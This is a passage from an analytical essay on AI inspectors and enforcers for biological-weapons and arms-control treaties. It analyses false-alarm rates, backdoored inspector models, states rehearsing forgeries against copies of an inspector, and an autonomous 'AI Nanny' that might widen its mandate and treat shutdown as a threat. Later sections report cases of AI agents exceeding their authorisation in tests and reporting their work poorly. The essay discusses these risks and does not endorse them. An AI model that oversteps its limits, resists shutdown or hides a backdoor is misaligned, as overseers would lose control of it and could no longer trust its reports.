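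- helping states to prepare and improve their annual reports;
- flagging potentially dangerous research;
- monitoring supply chains, detecting biological incidents early and tracing who caused them;
- screening orders for synthetic DNA.

DiNanno said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", which was much weaker than Trump's promise. When an NGO representative asked how AI could be prepared for verification and how to ensure that it worked, the speakers avoided the questions.

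The proposal had gained little detail by the following summer. The United States had suggested uses for AI but had not said what data the system would examine, who would run it or how it would handle a suspected violation. CBW Events reported that when the working group on strengthening the convention met in August 2026, the only working paper at the opening came from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities. UNIDIR and the convention's support unit held two discussions that week on how science and technology could support the treaty (UNIDIR (2026)).

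Specialists disagreed about whether this mattered. Jean Pascal Zanders, who writes The Trench, compared the December event to thin gruel and found that most of the suggested uses had little to do with verification. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) agreed that AI could not fill the gap on its own, but thought diplomats should take advantage of the political signal. Russia had called the proposal "brilliant", and Fluegel suggested that the chance to export American AI might keep Washington interested.

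Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, argued that governments should decide what verification is meant to achieve before they design the tools. This is the right order, because an AI cannot measure compliance until governments agree on what it should look for. Lentzos also argued that AI could add to declarations, consultations and on-site checks but could not replace them.

Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a more concrete plan, a one-year voluntary trial in which an AI would compare states' reports with public information. If the AI flagged a state, that state would receive the reasons and could reply in writing. Formal consultations would follow if doubts remained. The trial would be cheap and would intrude little. Its proposed measures of success include better reports, wide participation and the number of questions resolved, but it could do well on all of these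 without showing that the AI can find a weapons programme. A better test would add a harmless mock programme, like the germ-production plant the Pentagon built in Nevada, and check whether the AI detected it.

### How many alarms would be right

Even a very accurate AI would raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Let V be the number of violators, H the number of lawful laboratories, D the detection probability and F the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is:

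VD / (VD + HF)

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 laboratories are making weapons, and that the AI detects 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful laboratories. On average, it will flag 9.5 violators and about 100 lawful laboratories, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

| False alarm rate | Average number of false alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
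|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9.5 | 90% |

For 90 per cent of its alarms to be correct, the inspector can raise only about 1.06 false alarms alongside the 9.5 correct ones. That is a false alarm rate of about 1 in 9,500 (1.06 divided by 9,990).

A more capable AI might achieve that rate, but proving it would be difficult. If a test produces no false alarms at n lawful laboratories, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 9,500 would therefore require testing about 28,500 laboratories known to be lawful, nearly three times as many as the example contains.

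The detection probability is also hard to establish. An AI would have to catch 59 violators in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its detection rate is at least 95 per cent. Fewer than 59 biological weapons programmes are known. Mock programmes could provide some of the missing test cases, but a real violator might hide in ways that the test designers had not imagined.

### Why alarms lead back to site visits

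The alarms would still be useful, because inspectors could visit 109 laboratories instead of 10,000. If they found proof at 90 per cent of the violators among them and wrongly accused 2 per cent of the lawful laboratories, they would make about 8.6 correct accusations and 2 false ones. About 81 per cent of their accusations would then be right.

This improvement depends on the visit supplying new evidence. If the AI wrongly flagged a laboratory for buying an unusual amount of growth medium, running the same records through it again would probably repeat the mistake. Inspectors would need to see what is in the tanks, take samples and talk to the staff.

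The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to visit a flagged laboratory. A refusal would be only weak evidence of guilt, because lawful laboratories have secrets too. If every flagged violator and half of the flagged lawful laboratories refused, about 16 per cent of those refusing would be violators, compared with 9 per cent of all flagged laboratories. That is still far too low to justify sanctions.

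### An inspector that reveals only a verdict

AI might make visits more acceptable by examining secrets without passing them on. The information barriers developed for warheads do this for a single measurement. An AI could answer a broader question, such as whether anything in a company's files and laboratory data indicates work on a banned weapon. The company would give the AI complete access on a sealed computer, the AI would report only yes or no, and the company would then erase the AI's memory.

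In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a similar check on AI itself, in which an AI trusted by both sides could test a rival's model for complex properties without revealing anything else about it. They think this would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in AI technology. Until better methods exist, they would often rely on physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, which a state with secrets would most like to avoid.

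If it worked, such an inspector would ease the conflict between transparency and security, because a state could open more of its secrets to inspection without helping an enemy. The number of questions would need a limit, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among about a million, even though each answer reveals little.

A verdict without evidence also gives doubters no reason to accept it. When governments disagreed about Iran and Syria, they could examine the inspectors' measurements, and the accused states could try to explain them. An AI that reported only "violation" would give the Security Council nothing to examine. Reporting its reasons would make the verdict more convincing but would reveal some of the secrets the AI was supposed to protect. A verdict alone is therefore more useful for reassuring governments that a state is innocent than for convicting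 a guilty one, provided they trust the AI.

### Who builds the inspector

Governments can test a radiation detector with a known radioactive source. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. It finds no equivalent for AI, because methods of interpreting a model's inner workings do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. The paper is about military AI, but the same objection applies to an AI inspector.

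A builder could hide a rule inside the model. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A government that built the inspector could train it to approve any site whose files contained a certain phrase. Taking apart an identical copy of an information barrier can expose a rigged circuit, but taking apart a copy of the model might not reveal the hidden rule.

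Each side could instead supply its own AI, and both could examine the same files. If a report of a violation from either model were enough for an accusation, a hostile government could rig its model to report one. If both models had to agree, the inspected state could block any accusation by rigging its own model to report nothing.

Letting a state study the AI inspector in advance would also let it practise deceiving the inspector. If each forged set of records has a 1 per cent chance of fooling the AI, a state that tests 300 forgeries on a private copy has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. Human inspectors make mistakes too, but a state can't test its forgeries on an exact copy of a human inspector.

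The computers also need checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small computing centres that both sides can physically secure and monitoring devices that both sides have vetted. It warns that untrusted chip suppliers pose severe security problems and that many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested against determined attackers.

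Ownership of an AI inspector would be contentious even if it worked perfectly. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, some governments would resist a system controlled by one country, such as the United States, or by one company. Fluegel thinks Washington would be interested in exporting American AI, but that could make the inspector less acceptable to other governments.

The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has denied that the agency blindly follows the conclusions of "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. Grossi said AI helps to filter and order information, while people inspect and draw the conclusions. The IAEA's 2025 workshop report also says AI cannot recommend safeguards conclusions. Some of the report's technical claims, such as that AI does not reason, are out of date, but there is still a good case for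 keeping people responsible, because governments can question an inspector about a finding and hold the agency to account for it.

### Planted and missing data

A trustworthy AI can still reach the wrong verdict from bad data. A violator could invent hospital orders to explain its purchases of growth medium, and a rival could plant records to make an innocent laboratory look guilty. The IAEA workshop warned that AI makes pictures, video and documents much easier to fake convincingly. An AI inspector could look for contradictions between sources, but a government that controls the customs office, the hospitals and the laboratory can make their records agree. Records held abroad are harder to falsify, as Iraq found when UNSCOM asked the country's foreign suppliers what they had sold.

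Leaving data out is simpler than forging it. A company could give the AI every file from its vaccine plant and none from a second, undeclared building. The AI could then truthfully report that the files contained no sign of a weapon, even if the company was making one in the second building.

Baker and colleagues separate checks on declared activity from the search for undeclared activity. Their confidential checks can test whether a state uses its known AI data centres as it claims. To find secret data centres, they look to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, with satellite pictures and public information as supplements.

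## An AI that enforces the ban itself

An AI that found a secret biological weapons laboratory could also shut it down. It might lock the doors, wipe the software that controls the equipment or send robots to seize the germs, all without waiting for governments to agree. Goertzel's AI Nanny would work this way.

### The case for automatic enforcement

Governments have often known about a violation and failed to stop it, most clearly in North Korea. The Security Council has rarely imposed sanctions promptly after a finding of non-compliance.

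A government considering a secret programme has to weigh the chance that somebody detects it and the chance that others then stop it. Suppose detection is 60 per cent likely and an effective response to detection is 20 per cent likely. The programme then has a 12 per cent chance of being stopped (0.6 × 0.2). Perfect detection would raise this only to 20 per cent, whereas a certain response would raise it to 60 per cent.

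An enforcer that needed no vote would also be faster. A state can turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but the IAEA's Board took fifteen months to send its latest finding on Iran to the Security Council. The enforcer would also have no allies to protect, unlike the United States, which kept sending aid to Pakistan.

The argument overstates how often response was the problem. The Soviet germ programme and Iraq's uranium enrichment stayed hidden for years, and an enforcer can't act on a programme it hasn't found.

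Besides vetoes, the risk of war was an obstacle to a response. American officials considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon complex in 1994, but they feared a war in which North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. An AI would face the same danger unless it could disable the artillery too, and an AI that could do that could probably defeat most armies.

Automatic enforcement would also make false alarms much more harmful. Inspectors who visit a lawful laboratory by mistake waste a few days, but an enforcer would close the laboratory. An enforcer that treated Iraq's missing growth medium as proof of an anthrax stockpile would have attacked the country over anthrax that no longer existed. The AI could limit the damage with reversible measures, such as disabling a laboratory's equipment while people investigate. That would bring back some of the delay and, if the investigators answer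 to governments, some of the politics.

The procedure that restored sanctions on Iran in 2025, despite Russian and Chinese objections, is an arms control precedent for a partly automatic response. China's trade with Iran has weakened those sanctions. An AI with its own means of enforcement could act without China's cooperation but would still need some way to overcome China's resistance.

### Three ways to install the AI

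The strongest states could block such an AI by refusing to accept it or by attacking it. Whoever installs it therefore needs either their consent or the power to override them.

| Who installs the AI | Nearest precedent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| All the great powers, by a treaty that also binds them | The Baruch Plan | They give up their veto and obey the ban |
| One state or company, by force | The disarmament of Iraq after 1991 and the invasion of 2003 | Enough power to override everyone else |
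| A few powers that exempt themselves | The NPT | They agree among themselves and win or compel acceptance from others |

Turchin and colleagues compare an internationally built AI to the Baruch Plan and to CERN, the European physics laboratory. They think an AI Nanny may require a united world government, which is unlikely to form peacefully under present conditions. A disaster might change that, such as a computer virus built with AI that wrecks infrastructure in many countries.

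Past disasters give this idea only modest support. India's nuclear test and Iraq's chemical attacks led countries to coordinate their export controls, but this required them to give up little sovereignty. The Baruch Plan failed even though it was proposed less than a year after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities.

A treaty would also have to settle who takes the first risk, which the Baruch Plan did not do. States would have to admit the AI's sensors and robots before they knew it would protect them. The country that hosted its computers would have the best chance of seizing or altering it. Spreading the computers across several countries would reduce this risk, much as Baruch's authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles.

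Some states would probably refuse to join. Turchin and colleagues suggest integrating most of the world peacefully and the remaining "rogue states" by force. Force might work against a small country, but if a state that refuses has nuclear weapons, the treaty's members face the same dangers as a single state that imposes the AI.

The United States had the best opportunity to impose a ban by force between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet bomb. The Security Council did impose disarmament on Iraq in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war. In 2003 the United States and Britain acted as both judge and enforcer, and they were wrong about Iraq's weapons.

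Turchin and colleagues warn that if an AI built in one country stopped another country from building its own, this might count as an act of war under international law. Rivals who expected to be stopped might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Even planning to build such an AI could attract the attention of foreign intelligence services. The risk of a first strike depends on whether rivals learn of the project in time and believe it will work, but its builders could not count on keeping such a large project secret.

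A company would be in an even weaker position. No company has run an arms control regime, and a company's data centres are on some government's territory. Turchin and colleagues note that a superpower might get its AI by seizing a private company's work.

Going by the NPT, the great powers would most readily accept an AI that exempted them from the ban. But such an exemption would do more harm with some technologies than it has with nuclear weapons. States with nuclear weapons can deter each other from using them, but deterrence does not stop a germ from escaping a laboratory, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk.

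An enforcer would also make the exemption more valuable. The IAEA can report that a country is building a bomb, but it cannot stop the country. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built bombs even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-armed states. If an AI stopped every newcomer, the exempt states could keep their advantage for as long as the AI worked. Other countries would have much stronger reasons to resist than they had in 1968, when the treaty opened for signature.

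### Whether the mandate would stay narrow

The mandates of most arms control regimes have grown, usually because members decided to widen them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added novichoks to the schedules and gave the OPCW the power to name perpetrators in Syria. Nuclear suppliers added dual-use goods to their lists. An inspectorate's staff can also widen its work by reading existing rules more broadly. Russia and some other states suspected the IAEA's staff of doing this with the "state-level concept".

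Under the older method, the type of plant and the amount of nuclear material determined how often inspectors came. Similar plants therefore received similar inspections in every country with the same kind of agreement. Under the state-level concept, the IAEA's staff use everything they know about a country to plan inspections for the country as a whole.

In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, traces the idea to the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's programme. From 2002 the IAEA planned inspections this way in countries where it had concluded that everything had been declared. For instance, if it was satisfied that a country had no secret reprocessing plant, it could inspect an ordinary power reactor once a year instead of four times.

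In 2010 the safeguards department set out plans to extend the approach to all states, and in 2012 Russia began to object. This surprised Rockwood, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a recognised nuclear power, did not have the kind of safeguards agreement in question. Other governments had doubts too. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), the IAEA had used several names for its evolving approach and had to clarify whether its deep investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use elsewhere.

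The Russian diplomat Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, set out the objections:

- Plans made separately for each country are more open to political influence than fixed technical criteria.
- The IAEA could use information from foreign governments, organisations and even individuals, with no proper way to guarantee that it was genuine. Intelligence services might try to turn the safeguards department into "their branch".
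- The list of factors the staff would consider was incomplete, and some factors, such as how well a state cooperates, were matters of opinion.
- A state without an Additional Protocol might face an "endless quest" for undeclared activity.

Berdennikov wanted the IAEA to disclose the source of any outside information and defend that information before the Board. This would have let accused states answer false allegations, but it would also have exposed informants, so governments would probably have shared less.

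Rockwood replied that the IAEA had always had the authority to look for undeclared material. The negotiators of the model safeguards agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state reported, and the Board confirmed the wider reading several times between 1991 and 1993. Some critics accepted that inspectors could follow up signs of undeclared work but denied that they could search for such signs. Rockwood recalled that Hans Blix compared this to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

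The members won several concessions. After seven rounds of consultations in 2014, the Director General issued a report in which the IAEA (2014) said the concept operated within the existing legal framework and would create no new rights or obligations, and promised that political considerations would play no part.

That September, the IAEA's General Conference, which represents all member states, called by consensus for close consultation with each state and for that state's agreement on practical arrangements.

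Rockwood has the better legal case, and a return to the older method would have helped states that hide their work away from declared plants, as Iraq did. But Berdennikov was right that the change gave the staff more discretion. Fixed criteria are easier for members to supervise, but also easier for a violator to plan around. The disagreement lasted, and Hibbs (2020) wrote that Washington and Moscow had been drifting apart on nuclear verification for about a decade.

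An AI could widen its mandate in the same way, by working out what its task requires. To prevent engineered pandemics, it might decide to control DNA synthesis, then the training of biologists, then any computer that could help design a germ. It might also treat an attempt to switch it off as a threat to the ban. Turchin and colleagues expect that almost any first powerful AI would find it useful to build military infrastructure to stop rival AIs and keep people from switching it off.

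When members widen a mandate themselves, they can argue about it first and vote against it. They had less control over the IAEA's state-level concept, but they could still demand explanations, and the agency needed their cooperation to inspect. An AI that could enforce its own reading of its task would not need members' cooperation.

A fixed list of bans would limit this kind of growth, but it would go out of date, as the chemical schedules did. A ban defined by purpose would cover new weapons but would leave the AI to judge what people intend. The safest compromise is probably a list that only the members can change. They would have to accept delays like the one over novichoks, and the AI would have to leave any unlisted weapon alone, even one it considered deadly.

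### Who would verify the enforcer

Before switching on an enforcer, governments would want evidence that it would act only against violations and would continue to do so. According to a summary on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, the AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe enforcer of this kind (an "AI Nanny") would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "friendly" AI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interest.

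An AI that enforced a ban on biological weapons, for example, would have to understand what people mean by a weapon, weigh the harm to bystanders, resist deception, accept correction and keep its goals unchanged as it learned. A friendly AI with much wider responsibilities would need all of these abilities too.

One argument that a limited enforcer would be easier to build is that it would not need an account of what a good future looks like. If it never rewrote itself, its builders also would not have to keep its goals stable through many rounds of self-improvement. Turchin and colleagues suggest making it less intelligent as well, so that its ability would come from a huge store of data and recorded solutions. It would consist of many opaque neural networks, which it would find hard to improve, and its size would keep it from copying itself onto the internet.

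The opacity meant to hinder self-improvement would also hinder anyone checking the system, which is a serious drawback of this design. Opacity also would not stop an AI from training a successor.

How intelligent the enforcer must be depends on what it has to stop. A fairly simple system might lock a freezer or cut the power to a centrifuge. An AI enforcing a ban on superintelligence would have to outmatch the best AI that a violator could build, and one overriding a great power would have to defeat that country's armed forces. Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument is therefore strongest against an enforcer that would not need the great powers' consent. A weaker system would be easier to make safe, but it would need their support.

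The enforcer would also have to stay safe for a long time. Goertzel's AI Nanny could hold power for up to 200 years. If it had a 1 per cent chance each year of starting to abuse that power, it would have about a 13 per cent chance (0.99^200) of lasting 200 years without doing so. To raise this to 95 per cent, its builders would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 1 in 3,900. They could not demonstrate such a low risk with a few years of trials, especially if the AI could tell a trial from real use.

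### Whether AI agents stay within their tasks

Current AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes break rules to finish them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of cases. Its Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal but still cut web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

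A more serious case occurred when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The institute asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

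Anthropic had already found that its models had broken into real systems during other cyber tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic reported that the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercises, except when they tried to end the task, and did not hide what they had done. But Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

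OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the standard for "staying within scope and authorization" or for how it reported its work to users, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. An AI enforcer that reported its work poorly would be especially hard to supervise, because people would rely partly on its reports to learn what it had done.

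These incidents show that an AI can exceed its authority without having any wider goal. In the cyber tests, Anthropic's models were pursuing the narrow task they had been given, as a limited protective AI would.

The evidence is weaker on how often future systems would misbehave. The highest rate comes from one kind of exercise run with safeguards turned off, and developers may learn to train the behaviour away. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour in its cyber tests is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but an enforcer's ordinary work might include cyberattacks on weapons laboratories.

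The companies could also intervene. OpenAI kept its model from the public, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. These measures work because people still control the computers and the network. An enforcer strong enough to override governments might not leave people that control.

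### How inspectors' weaknesses protect against abuse

States can expel inspectors, as North Korea did, withhold their funding, or ignore their findings, as the United States did over Iraq. These actions have weakened arms control, but states can also use them against an inspectorate that abuses its position.

The Security Council was able to replace UNSCOM after the American spying became public. If UNSCOM had commanded robots that nobody could remove, whoever had infiltrated it might have gained control of a military force inside Iraq.

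Inspectorates also depend on people who can refuse an order, resign or object in public. Two former OPCW inspectors objected in public over Douma. Their case looks weak, but an organisation has more trouble hiding a real abuse when its staff can speak out. An AI enforcer might have no such staff.

Governments could try to preserve some of these protections by keeping the right to stop the AI. If any great power could stop it alone, each would again have a veto over enforcement. If all five permanent members of the Security Council had to agree to stop it, one of them could protect an AI that was abusing its power in that country's favour. A possible compromise is to require a three-quarters vote, as the OPCW's Executive Council does to stop a challenge inspection. But a vote may come too late to prevent deaths from a mistaken attack, whereas a mistaken inspection ends within days.

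Any such rule also assumes that the AI would obey the vote. Inspectors have little choice, because they need visas, salaries and transport from the states they inspect. No arms control body has been able to work without this kind of support, but an AI that controlled its own robots, computers and power supply could. Its obedience would depend entirely on how its builders had designed and trained it.
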